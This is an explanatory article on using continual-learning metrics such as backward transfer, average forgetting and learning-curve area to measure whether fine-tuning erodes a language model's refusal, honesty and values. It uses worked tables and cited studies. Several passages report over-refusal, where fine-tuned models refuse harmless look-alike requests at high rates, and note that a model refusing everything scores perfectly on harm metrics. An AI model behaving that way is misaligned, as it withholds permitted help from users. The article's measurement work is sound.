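# Measuring the retention of refusal, honesty and values with backward transfer and forgetting metrics

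## What backward transfer, average forgetting and learning-curve area measure

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with models that learn tasks one after another instead of all at once. Its standard metrics measure how well a model learns each new task and how much it retains of the older ones. They include backward transfer, average forgetting and learning-curve area, which date from work on image classifiers in 2017 and 2018. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, still lists average performance, forgetting, forward transfer and backward transfer as the four main metrics. Developers of language models have a similar concern, that a model that refused harmful requests, answered honestly and kept to its intended values may no longer do so after another round of training. The existing metrics are an obvious candidate for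 measuring that loss.

A large language model is first trained to predict text using a very large collection of it, which is called pre-training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as legal documents or programming exercises. It changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. Alignment training is fine-tuning that teaches a model how to behave, for example to be helpful and to decline dangerous requests. According to *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), pre-training supplies broad capabilities, while the later training largely shapes whether and when a model refuses. That later training includes learning to imitate example answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of answers to steer the model. It can also go too far and make a model refuse harmless requests, which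 is called over-refusal.

A checkpoint is a saved state of the model. M0 is the checkpoint of the aligned model before further fine-tuning, and Mk is the checkpoint after the k-th stage of fine-tuning.

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill while it learns a new one. The usual explanation, given by Kumari, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) in *Continual Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, is that training on a first task sets the weights to values that suit that task. Training on a second task then changes the same weights to fit the new examples, and nothing in the procedure keeps them suitable for the first task.

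Refusal can decay in this way even when the new training data contain nothing harmful. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned the language model Llama-3-8B on code generation, German-language summarisation and science questions in sequence, testing all six possible orders. They tracked the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with, as labelled by a judge (here a purpose-built classifier). The rate was 5.8% at M0 and averaged 33.5% at M3.

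### The score table, backward transfer and forward transfer

Suppose a small text classifier learns three tasks in order: sorting news stories into four topics, telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and telling spam from ordinary email. Each task has a held-out test set. After training on each task, the experimenter runs all three tests, including those for tasks the classifier has not yet been trained on. The accuracies below are invented.

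| | Task 1: news | Task 2: reviews | Task 3: spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After stage 1 (news) | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| After stage 2 (reviews) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| After stage 3 (spam) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

This is the score table R, where R(i,j) is the score on task j after training stage i. For example, R(2,1) is the accuracy on news after the classifier has trained on reviews, which is 0.80. The diagonal entries R(1,1), R(2,2) and R(3,3) are the scores on each task just after the classifier has finished learning it. The top row holds the accuracies of an untrained network, which are about what guessing would give.

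The table and the first metrics built on it come from *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017). The simplest metric is average accuracy, the mean of the bottom row, which is (0.70 + 0.75 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.80. It doesn't measure how accuracy changed during training. A classifier that reached 0.80 on every task and kept it would get the same score as this one, which learned the first two tasks better and then partly forgot them.

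Backward transfer brings the history in. With T tasks, it is the mean over the earlier tasks of the final score minus the score just after learning:

Backward transfer = 1/(T − 1) × Σ [R(T,i) − R(i,i)], for i = 1 to T − 1

The average excludes the last task because no training follows it. In the example, news goes from 0.90 to 0.70 and reviews from 0.85 to 0.75, so backward transfer is (−0.20 − 0.10) / 2 = −0.15. A negative value means the model got worse at the earlier tasks on average, while a positive value means later training improved them, which sometimes happens when tasks have something in common.

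Forward transfer runs the other way along the sequence. It measures how much earlier training helps with a task that the model has not yet trained on:

Forward transfer = 1/(T − 1) × Σ [R(i−1,i) − b(i)], for i = 2 to T

Here b(i) is the accuracy of a randomly initialised network on task i. Just before each task's training stage, accuracy was 0.55 on reviews and 0.70 on spam, against 0.50 for guessing on both, which gives (0.05 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.125. A randomly initialised network is a poor baseline for a language model that is already trained, so *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) subtracts the starting model's score instead.

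Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a plain network on twenty tasks, each consisting of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass over each task's data, average accuracy was 0.53 and backward transfer was −0.08. With five passes, accuracy fell to 0.43 and backward transfer to −0.40, because longer training on each task did more damage to the others. Their own method, which stores a few old examples and blocks updates that would make the model worse on them, reached an accuracy of 0.86 and backward transfer of +0.05 with one pass.

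### Average forgetting and intransigence

Backward transfer uses only two entries from each column of the table, the diagonal one and the last. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, objected that this leaves out whatever happens in between. Their measure starts from the best score the model ever had on the task before the final stage:

Average forgetting = 1/(T − 1) × Σ [best of R(1,i), …, R(T−1,i) − R(T,i)], for i = 1 to T − 1

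For average forgetting, positive values mean loss. In the example, the best earlier scores are 0.90 on news and 0.85 on reviews, so average forgetting is (0.20 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.15. This equals backward transfer with the opposite sign because both best scores are diagonal entries.

If training on reviews also helped with news, so that R(2,1) were 0.94 instead of 0.80 and the other scores stayed the same, backward transfer would still be −0.15, because its formula does not use R(2,1). News would now fall from its best score by 0.94 − 0.70 = 0.24, and average forgetting would rise to (0.24 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.17. Chaudhry and colleagues illustrate the same difference with a single task whose accuracy is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four stages. Their measure gives a loss of 0.3, while backward transfer gives a loss of 0.2.

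The best earlier score on a task cannot be lower than the score just after learning it, because that score is one of those the best is chosen from. Average forgetting is therefore always at least as large as backward transfer with its sign reversed, as *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (Smith, Kuhlmann and colleagues, 2026) points out. The two are equal when every task's score peaks right after its own training.

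Papers differ on two details of the formula, which affects comparisons between their figures. First, the formula gives a negative number if the final score on a task beats all earlier ones. Chaudhry and colleagues read this as positive backward transfer, whereas Smith and colleagues record zero. Second, the original formula searches every earlier stage for the best score, including stages before the model trained on the task. Smith and colleagues begin the search at the task's own stage, as do Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Brain-inspired hierarchical modularity for general continual learning*. Suppose the classifier had scored 0.88 on reviews after the news stage and then 0.85 after training on reviews. The original formula would put the loss on reviews at 0.13, while Smith and colleagues' version would put it at 0.10. This difference matters more for language models because they often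 do well on a task before training on it, which an untrained classifier seldom does.

Other papers keep the names but change the formulas more, so a figure for "forgetting" is of little use without its formula. *FreeMOCA* (2026), on malicious code analysis, defines forgetting as the size of the negative part of backward transfer. *TFGN* (2026) uses relative changes in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so a rise from 10 to 12 counts as −0.2. Its forgetting measure compares the perplexity just after training with the worst value at any later stage, even if the model has recovered by the end.

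A model can also score well on all these measures by learning nothing. If the classifier had stayed at 0.55 on reviews through stages 2 and 3, its backward transfer and forgetting on that task would both be zero. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore pair forgetting with intransigence, the inability to learn a new task. Intransigence on task k is the accuracy on that task of a reference model trained on the data of tasks 1 to k together, minus R(k,k). If the reference model reached 0.88 on reviews, the classifier in the table would have an intransigence of 0.88 − 0.85 = 0.03 on that task, and the classifier that stayed at 0.55 would have an intransigence of 0.33.

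This problem occurs in practice. Smith and colleagues compared several methods on handwritten digits that arrive two classes at a time. Learning without Forgetting, an older method, had the best backward transfer, +0.1 points, but a final accuracy of 24.2%. Their own method had a backward transfer of −1.2 points and a final accuracy of 98.3%.

### Learning-curve area

The third metric concerns speed. Networks learn from mini-batches, small groups of examples that they process one group at a time, and Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, wanted to know how good a model is after the first few of them. Let Z(b) be the accuracy on a task after b mini-batches of that task's own training, averaged over all tasks. Then

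Learning-curve area up to β = 1/(β + 1) × [Z(0) + Z(1) + … + Z(β)]

The score table has too few rows for this, since it records only the ends of stages. Suppose the experimenter also tests after the first and second mini-batch of each stage:

| Mini-batches of the task's own stage | News | Reviews | Spam | Mean, Z(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
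| 2 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

With β = 2, the area is (0.50 + 0.65 + 0.75) / 3, or about 0.63. A slower learner with means of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 would get 0.55, even if it ended each stage at the same accuracy. Chaudhry and colleagues set β to 10, with ten examples per mini-batch, so their figure covers roughly the first hundred examples of each task. The area at β = 0 corresponds only loosely to forward transfer, although they equate the two. In the example, Z(0) is 0.50 and forward transfer is 0.125, because forward transfer subtracts the baseline and leaves out the first task.

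Learning-curve area does not measure retention. In the same experiments, progressive networks had the worst area even though they cannot forget anything, because they add a new set of weights for every task. The speed of first learning is mostly irrelevant for an alignment property, meaning a behaviour that the model should keep whatever else it learns. The idea of averaging a score along a curve can also be applied to alignment properties, and it belongs with the other ways of summarising a whole sequence.

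### What the metrics take for granted

These formulas all suit a classifier that is trained on tasks in sequence and scored on each one. They rest on five assumptions, each of which is doubtful for refusal, honesty or values.

1. Every task has its own training stage. Without one there is no R(i,i) to subtract. The difficulty already arises inside continual learning: *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025) calls forward transfer and forgetting not well-defined where the boundaries between tasks are blurry, and *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026) stops separating forward from backward transfer because its tasks come round repeatedly. Alignment training usually happened before M0, so refusal has no diagonal entry in a table of later stages, and *TRACE* (2023), a benchmark for continual learning in language models, measures the change in safety from the starting model's score instead.

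2. The score is an accuracy, and higher is always better. Yan and colleagues state the second half as a condition. Where lower is better, as with perplexity, reversing the subtraction is enough, and *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) does just that. Reversing the attack success rate does not cure the problem, because a model that refuses everything then gets full marks. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed stored examples, mostly refusals, into the fine-tuning of another model, Mistral-7B, its attack success rate fell from 52.1% to 1.0%. Its over-refusal rate, the share of harmless test requests that it refused, went from 13.0% to 66.4% on a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. On the reversed score alone, this is a gain of 51.1 points.

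3. Test items are interchangeable. Accuracy gives each item the same weight, so a gain on one cancels a loss on any other. The harmful test set that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used has 240 prompts, on subjects from harassment to chemical and biological weapons, and each moves the rate by about 0.4 points. A model that stops writing insults and starts explaining nerve agents can keep the same score.

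4. Tasks share one scale, or else the average over tasks has no clear meaning. Even the invented table strains this. News lost 0.20 and reviews 0.10, yet guessing gives 0.25 on the first and 0.50 on the second, so each lost about 30% of what it had gained over guessing. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado average forgetting over an accuracy and two different measures of text similarity. With alignment properties the mixture gets worse: a refusal rate and a judge's rating of honesty from 1 to 10 have no common unit.

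5. The right answers stay the same. A photograph of a cat will be a photograph of a cat after any number of training stages. Kumari and colleagues describe the opposite case, concept drift, in which the correct label for the same input changes, as the reading of chest X-rays for COVID did with new findings. Developers revise what a model should refuse, and facts go out of date, so a model that has rightly changed its answer can look as if it had forgotten the old one.

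## Laying out the score table when alignment came first

Measuring what fine-tuning does to alignment first requires deciding what the rows and columns of the score table stand for. Each checkpoint gets a row. Choosing the columns is harder because alignment properties usually have no training stage in the table and therefore no diagonal entry.

Researchers have dealt with this in two ways. In the alignment-first design, alignment training ends at M0 and every later stage teaches an unrelated skill, such as programming. This design measures how much alignment a model loses when it learns something else, which is what most developers want to know. In the sequential-alignment design, the tasks are alignment objectives, so a model might learn harmlessness in one stage and helpfulness in the next. This design measures how much of the earlier alignment the model keeps after later rounds.

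### When alignment ends at M0

Suppose a developer teaches an aligned model Python and then JavaScript, and tests both skills and three alignment properties at every checkpoint. The made-up scores below all run from 0 to 1, and higher is always better. Real scores for these properties often don't follow this convention.

| | Refusal | Honesty | Values | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
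| M0 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| M1 (after Python) | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| M2 (after JavaScript) | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Let s(j) be the stage in which the model learned whatever column j tests. Backward transfer is then the average of R(T,j) − R(s(j),j) over all columns that have some later training. For Python, s(j) is 1. For refusal, honesty and values it is 0, because the model learned all three before the first stage. With 0 in place of s(j), and P alignment properties, the formula becomes

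Backward transfer = 1/P × Σ [R(T,j) − R(0,j)], for j = 1 to P

Backward transfer is the average, over the P properties, of the final score minus the M0 score. The divisor is P rather than P − 1 because training follows every property, so there is no last task to leave out. In the example, refusal fell by 0.15, honesty by 0.04 and values by 0.03, so backward transfer is −0.22 / 3, or about −0.07.

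This result doesn't depend on the M1 row, so two rounds of testing would be enough to get it. Average forgetting does use that row. Honesty rose to 0.82 at M1 before falling to 0.76, so its loss is 0.06 instead of 0.04, and average forgetting is (0.15 + 0.06 + 0.03) / 3 = 0.08. Forward transfer can't be calculated here because it needs a score from before alignment training.

Python still has an ordinary diagonal entry, 0.70, and its backward transfer of +0.10 belongs in a separate average. Pooling it with the three alignment properties would give (−0.22 + 0.10) / 4 = −0.03, because the gain in Python would offset much of the loss in refusal.

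The formula also treats alignment as a single step, although developers usually align a model in several rounds. If refusal training made the model less honest before M0, R(0, honesty) already includes that loss, so the formula does not count it. Whether to subtract M0's score or an earlier checkpoint's is a separate decision.

An alignment property in this design works as a probe, a test that the experimenter repeats without ever training the model on it. In *PATH-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to agents that learn by storing notes on past tasks while their weights stay fixed. Retesting an agent on every task after every step would take too many tests, so they repeat one task at intervals while the agent works through 100 others. The reference is the agent's score after five warm-up tasks. Their "backward transfer" averages only the amounts by which later scores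 exceed this reference, and their "forgetting" only the amounts by which later scores fall short of it, so an agent can score high on both. On programming problems, an agent that looks up similar past tasks had a backward transfer of 6.21 points and forgetting of 11.51 points when most of the tasks in between were of a kind likely to help. Subtracting forgetting from backward transfer gives −5.30, the average change from the reference. This figure is the one to compare with the formula above, although it averages all the later tests instead of using only the last.

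### TRACE and its three deltas

*TRACE* used the alignment-first design in 2023. It trains a chat model on eight datasets in turn, with 5,000 examples from each. They range from Chinese social media posts and meeting transcripts to Python code, arithmetic and German news. It then measures three things that none of the stages set out to teach, namely general ability, instruction following and safety. The three measures, which it calls deltas, share one formula:

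Delta after stage t = 1/N × Σ [R(t,i) − R(0,i)], for i = 1 to N

N is the number of test sets for the ability. At the end of the sequence, this is the backward transfer derived above.

The general-ability delta covers six test sets. These are the results for two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, in percentage points, when every stage updated all of the model's weights:

| Test set | 7B at M0 | 7B at M8 | Change, 7B | Change, 13B |
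|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (factual knowledge) | 46.6 | 46.4 | −0.1 | −12.7 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 26.1 | 3.5 | −22.6 | −41.0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 40.2 | 30.1 | −10.1 | −30.2 |
| TyDiQA (questions in many languages) | 23.5 | 33.2 | +9.8 | +4.6 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 70.6 | 77.9 | +7.3 | +0.6 |
| PIQA (common sense) | 76.2 | 76.5 | +0.3 | −1.1 |
| General-ability delta | | | −2.6 | −13.3 |

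The smaller model lost most of its ability to do arithmetic, but its delta was only −2.6 because gains in other languages and in reading comprehension offset much of the loss in the average. Changes in alignment properties can cancel in the same way, so the table has to show the change in each column next to the mean.

The results also show why the skills taught in the stages should have their own average. When the 13B model replayed some old examples during training, its classic backward transfer on the eight taught tasks was +0.4 points, so it had forgotten essentially none of them. But its general-ability delta was −9.3, and its arithmetic score fell from 43.1 to 3.0.

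To measure safety, *TRACE* had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to 178 prompts that ask for hate speech, with one answer from the original model and one from the fine-tuned model. GPT-4 decided which answer was less harmful or called a tie. It judged every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, to reduce any preference for the first or second position. This method did not produce a safety score for each checkpoint, which the formula for the safety delta requires, so *TRACE* instead reported the share of comparisons that the fine-tuned model won. For both sizes of Llama 2 Chat, most comparisons ended in a tie, and *TRACE* concluded that training on general tasks leaves safety largely unaffected.

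That is weak evidence, because a tie can mean either that both models refused or that both wrote equally hateful text. A high share of ties is therefore compatible with any level of safety at M0. The prompts also cover only one kind of harm. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado scored each checkpoint separately on a broader set of harmful requests and found a large loss, though with a different model and different training tasks. Pairwise comparison can detect a big change. On instruction following, one fine-tuned model won 12% of its comparisons, tied 30% and lost 58%. But the method gives no M0 score to compare with another study's.

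More recent studies with the same layout do score the checkpoints separately. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats safety as the earlier task and arithmetic, sentiment classification or programming as the later one. It reports that continual learning methods also protect safety, and that DER, a method that stores old examples, gave the best balance between safety and usefulness.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, define alignment drift as the M0 score minus the current score, so a positive number means loss. Their score, VISAGE, measures how safe a model remains when its weights change slightly. They shift the weights in 100 random directions, record the attack success rate each time and average how far it falls below 100%. Fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B on a random selection of 3,000 harmless instructions lowered VISAGE from M0's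 78.5 to 57.0, a drift of 21.5 points. The same training raised the ordinary attack success rate from 2.1% to 12.7%, a change of 10.6 points, or about half the drift in VISAGE.

### When the model learns its alignment in stages

The main example of the sequential-alignment design comes from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on six datasets of prompts, each prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. The order was:

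1. Capybara, on following instructions
2. HC3, on answering questions as well as a person would
3. the harmlessness part of a collection called hh-rlhf
4. the helpfulness part of the same collection
5. Safe-RLHF, on being helpful within safety limits
6. TruthfulQA, on avoiding common misconceptions

At every stage, the model first learned to imitate the preferred answers and then to favour them over the rejected ones. Each dataset therefore has a diagonal entry, and the classic formula applies unchanged.

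The resulting average is still not equivalent to the one in the alignment-first design, where the same amount of training follows every property. Here the model had five later stages to forget Capybara but only one to forget Safe-RLHF, and the formula weights both equally. TruthfulQA came last, so backward transfer leaves it out and does not measure whether honesty lasts. The model also trained on harmlessness in both the third and fifth stages, so some of its apparent retention may be relearning.

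With experience replay, which mixes stored examples into later training, reversing the order of the datasets changed judge-scored backward transfer from −6.66 to −3.41. Some of that change may come from which datasets the average covers, and some from a real effect of training order on forgetting.

### High backward transfer with little learned

Li and colleagues compared their own method, LifeAlign, with several older ones. LifeAlign replays stored examples, concentrates training on answer pairs the model does not yet rank confidently, and reduces weight changes that overlap with those from earlier stages. Among the older methods, L2P keeps the model's weights fixed and learns short prompts to add to the input. O-LoRA trains a small set of extra weights for each task and keeps it from overlapping with the earlier sets. EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The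 figures below are averages over three scorers, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Backward transfer | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| L2P | +1.85 | 18.81 |
| LifeAlign | +0.91 | 37.67 |
| Experience replay | −4.46 | 32.22 |
| EWC | −8.75 | 26.09 |
| O-LoRA | −10.46 | 26.83 |

(The main results table of *LifeAlign* puts O-LoRA's final score at 23.50. That figure rests on a score of 6.83 from one of the scorers, where the scores for the six datasets average 16.83. The table above uses the corrected value.)

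Judged by backward transfer alone, L2P is the best method. It also has the lowest final score, about half of LifeAlign's. The explanation lies in the diagonal entries, which the paper does not print but which its other figures imply. Subtracting backward transfer from the mean final score on the first five datasets gives the mean of those entries. For the judge's ratings, the results are:

| Method | Just after each dataset's own stage | At the end | Backward transfer |
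|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 31.9 | 35.2 | +3.3 |
| LifeAlign | 52.9 | 54.2 | +1.3 |
| Experience replay | 52.6 | 45.9 | −6.7 |
| O-LoRA | 64.6 | 46.3 | −18.3 |

Separate models, each trained on only one of these datasets, average 51.9. L2P reached 31.9, 20 points lower, so it had little to forget. That shortfall is its intransigence, measured here against single-dataset training instead of the joint training that Chaudhry and colleagues use. O-LoRA learned the most and forgot the most, but it still ended 11 points above L2P.

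L2P's failure to learn therefore raises its backward transfer score. This flaw in the metric matters more here than it did with handwritten digits, where a classifier that had learned nothing would be obviously useless. A language model that has learned nothing from a round of harmlessness training still writes fluent answers, so readers could mistake a report of "positive backward transfer" on harmlessness for a good result.

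Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct had already gone through alignment training before the first stage, but the results tables have no row for the model at that point. Without one, we can't tell whether L2P's 31.9 is a small improvement on the starting model, no change or a decline.

### The same answers under different scorers

Two of the three scorers in *LifeAlign* measure how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. BLEU-4 counts matching runs of up to four words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. The third is a language-model judge, DeepSeek-V3, which rates answers from 1 to 10 using a separate rubric for each dataset.

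The size of the loss depends on the scoring method. O-LoRA's backward transfer is −1.93 by ROUGE-L, −11.16 by BLEU-4 and −18.28 by the judge. Part of the difference again comes from how much O-LoRA had learned and could therefore lose. By ROUGE-L, it averaged only 15.0 just after learning each dataset, compared with 24.0 for single-dataset training, but by the judge's ratings it had learned more than single-dataset training did.

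The choice of metric can also change the sign of backward transfer. When Li and colleagues applied LifeAlign to another model, Mistral-7B, backward transfer on the same answers was +1.76 by BLEU-4, −1.10 by ROUGE-L and −1.74 by the judge. A reader would conclude that later training had improved the earlier alignment if they saw only the BLEU-4 figure, or damaged it if they saw only the judge's.

Word overlap is a poor measure of alignment because a model can refuse politely in words that the reference answer does not use. On the harmlessness data, the final answers from experience replay scored 23.4 on ROUGE-L and those from O-LoRA scored 10.8, yet the judge rated the experience replay answers slightly lower, at 47.9 against 50.3. The judge's rating deserves more weight here, although it combines refusal of harmful requests and helpfulness on safe ones in a single number.

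A backward transfer value for sequential alignment should therefore appear alongside the score before the first stage, the score just after the property's own stage, and the final score, for each property and scorer. The score of a model trained on that property alone should be included too, since it shows how much there was to learn. Averages over scorers, like those in the first of the two tables above, are best left out because they mix units and can hide a change of sign.

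The alignment-first design needs fewer accompanying scores, because the score before the first stage is also the score just after the model learned alignment. The M0 score and the final score of each property are enough to show the loss. But a model can also keep its alignment by learning little of the new skill, so the table should include the gain on that skill too. For example, Bach and colleagues compared training on the examples with the smallest gradients, which change the weights least, with training on examples with mid-sized gradients. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest-gradient examples led to a lower attack success rate (13.3% against 18.3%), but also to a lower average score on the new tasks (44.5 against 46.4), which the attack success rates alone would not show.

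### Safety training as the new task

Some researchers reverse the table, treating general skills as the old tasks and alignment as the new one, to measure how much alignment training reduces those skills. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss the alignment tax and defines it as the score on general tests before safety training minus the score after it. This is the alignment-first formula with the sign reversed and with general skills in the columns that held the alignment properties.

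In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went through two rounds of safety training. Its score on StrongReject, a test of refusing harmful requests, rose from 56.6 to 99.9. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell 24 points, from 67.3 to 43.3. Its score on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, fell only 1.6 points, but that was most of its starting score of 1.9. This is another reason to print the starting score beside every difference.

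Like backward transfer, the tax doesn't account for how much the model learned, so a model that learns no safety has a tax of zero. Mixing general examples into the safety training cut the tax on IFEval to 8.1 points, but the StrongReject score reached only 75.7. Sun and colleagues' own method removes the part of each safety update that would interfere with general skills. It had a slightly higher tax, 9.6 points, and a StrongReject score of 94.5. Mixing looks better on the tax alone, although it raised the StrongReject score by only about half as much.

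Not every safety score improved. On a test about stereotypes, the model's score fell from 89.9 to 72.6 after the two rounds of safety training without either remedy, so even the "new task" needs more than one column. Studies can also differ on which tests measure skills and which measure alignment. Sun and colleagues group SimpleQA under truthfulness and count it among the general abilities to preserve, whereas Li and colleagues treat truthfulness as an alignment objective for the model to learn. A loss of truthfulness would count as alignment tax in the first study and as forgotten alignment in the second, so a report of either has to list the tests in each group.

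## Scoring refusal so that a difference between checkpoints can be read

Every checkpoint needs a number in the refusal column of the score table, and the usual choice is the attack success rate. Despite the name, the harmful requests used to measure it don't have to involve a trick. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used plain prompts, such as a request for help with poisoning a maths teacher.

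Some judges flag any answer that complies with the request, while others flag only answers with harmful content. The two labels can differ because an answer may discuss a dangerous subject without giving usable help. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied a judge of each kind to the same answers from fine-tuned models, the compliance rate was generally higher than the harm rate. For their smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, the harm rate often fell between the first and fifth pass over the training data while the compliance rate rose, so whether the model appeared to recover or get worse depended on the judge.

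For the over-refusal rate, the judge instead labels refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous, such as asking how to kill a Python process.

### Forgetting expressed as an attack success rate

*Unforgotten Safety* reports its results in this form. The experiments began with base versions of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B. Each model first had safety training on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless look-alikes, which produced M0. It then learned one of the three tasks in the table below. Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta, judged the answers to three sets of harmful requests, and the paper averages the three rates. These are the attack success rates for Llama 2 after each task, in per cent:

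| Training method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| DER | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The other two models did no better under ordinary fine-tuning. After mathematics, Mistral reached 83.7% and Gemma 78.8%, against 7.1% and 4.0% with DER.

Forgetting is each of these rates minus the rate at M0, which the paper shows only in a chart, without a number. The rate at M0 can't be below zero, so Llama 2 lost at most 66.0 points from fine-tuning on mathematics and at most 6.2 from fine-tuning on film reviews. All the methods started from the same checkpoint, so we can compare them without knowing the rate at M0. On mathematics, DER's rate ended 65.5 points below that of ordinary fine-tuning.

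### Why a lower rate is not always better

A model that refuses everything would show perfect retention on harmful prompts, so *Unforgotten Safety* also measured over-refusal, in a harder experiment where a tenth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. The table below shows the results for Llama 2 after fine-tuning on mathematics, in per cent. Lisa is another method that uses safety examples during fine-tuning.

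| Training method | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7 | 1.3 |
| Lisa | 1.8 | 18.0 |
| DER | 2.3 | 14.4 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 3.0 |

The last three methods are within a point of each other on attack success rate, but Lisa's over-refusal rate is six times that of Learning without Forgetting. (The paper prints identical attack success rates for Learning without Forgetting with and without the harmful examples, on all three tasks, so one set may be a copying error. With a fifth of the examples harmful, its rate rose to 55.6%, against 3.5% for DER.)

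Refusal therefore needs two columns in the score table, each with its own M0 score. Without the M0 over-refusal rate, we can't tell whether DER made Llama 2 more cautious or kept it as cautious as it already was. We need to decide how much over-refusal to accept for less harm only if we want to combine the columns.

### What a judge's errors do to a difference

Judges make two kinds of error. Sensitivity, s, is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge flags, and specificity, c, is the share of harmless answers that it leaves unflagged. If a is the true attack success rate, the judge correctly flags s × a of all answers and wrongly flags (1 − c) × (1 − a). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the sum in this form:

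Observed rate = (s + c − 1) × a + (1 − c)

Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. A true rate of 10% appears as 0.85 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 13.5%, and a true rate of 30% appears as 30.5%. The true rise is 20 points and the observed rise is 17. The term 1 − c cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

Observed change = (s + c − 1) × true change

A judge with constant error rates therefore shrinks every change by the same factor. As long as s + c is greater than 1, the sign of each change and the ranking of methods by their losses remain correct.

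The trouble starts when the error rates change between checkpoints. Suppose fine-tuning gives the model a new style of answer, and the judge's specificity on that style is 0.90. If the true rate stays at 10%, the observed rate is now 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.10 = 18%. The judge reports a loss of 4.5 points although the model is exactly as safe as before. With subscripts 0 and 1 for the earlier and later checkpoints, the full expression is

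Observed change = (s₁ + c₁ − 1) × (a₁ − a₀) + a₀ × (s₁ − s₀) − (1 − a₀) × (c₁ − c₀)

The last two terms come entirely from judge error. Specificity matters most when the model is fairly safe, because most answers are then harmless and the judge can wrongly flag any of them. If the true rate of harmful answers is 10%, a five-point fall in specificity adds 4.5 points to the measured rate, while a five-point fall in sensitivity removes only 0.5.

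A judge's overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) gives an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The expected observed rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second.

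### Correcting for the judge

Solving the first formula for a gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from epidemiology, where it serves to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges:

Estimated true rate = (observed rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

The values of s and c come from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have labelled by hand. Each checkpoint needs its own labelled answers, because s and c can change between checkpoints. In the example above, labelling answers from the later checkpoint gives the right specificity, 0.90, and the right rate, 10%. Reusing the specificity from M0, 0.95, would correct the observed 18% to 0.13 / 0.85 = 15.3%. The false loss would then grow from 4.5 points to 5.3, because the correction divides it by 0.85.

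Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how large this error can be with a weaker judge. He used language models to judge whether two models answered biology exam questions correctly. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. In one judge's raw labels, it was 12.7 points less accurate, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). For this judge, s + c − 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

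Calibrating separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer but gave an interval more than 100 points wide. A third method, PPI++, starts from the average of each model's hand labels and uses the judge only to refine it. It got the sign right, but its estimate of 14.9 points was too large. These results are a good reason to label some answers from every checkpoint that matters, although biology was the worse of Fiedler's two main cases and two checkpoints of one model will often be more alike than Gemma and Qwen.

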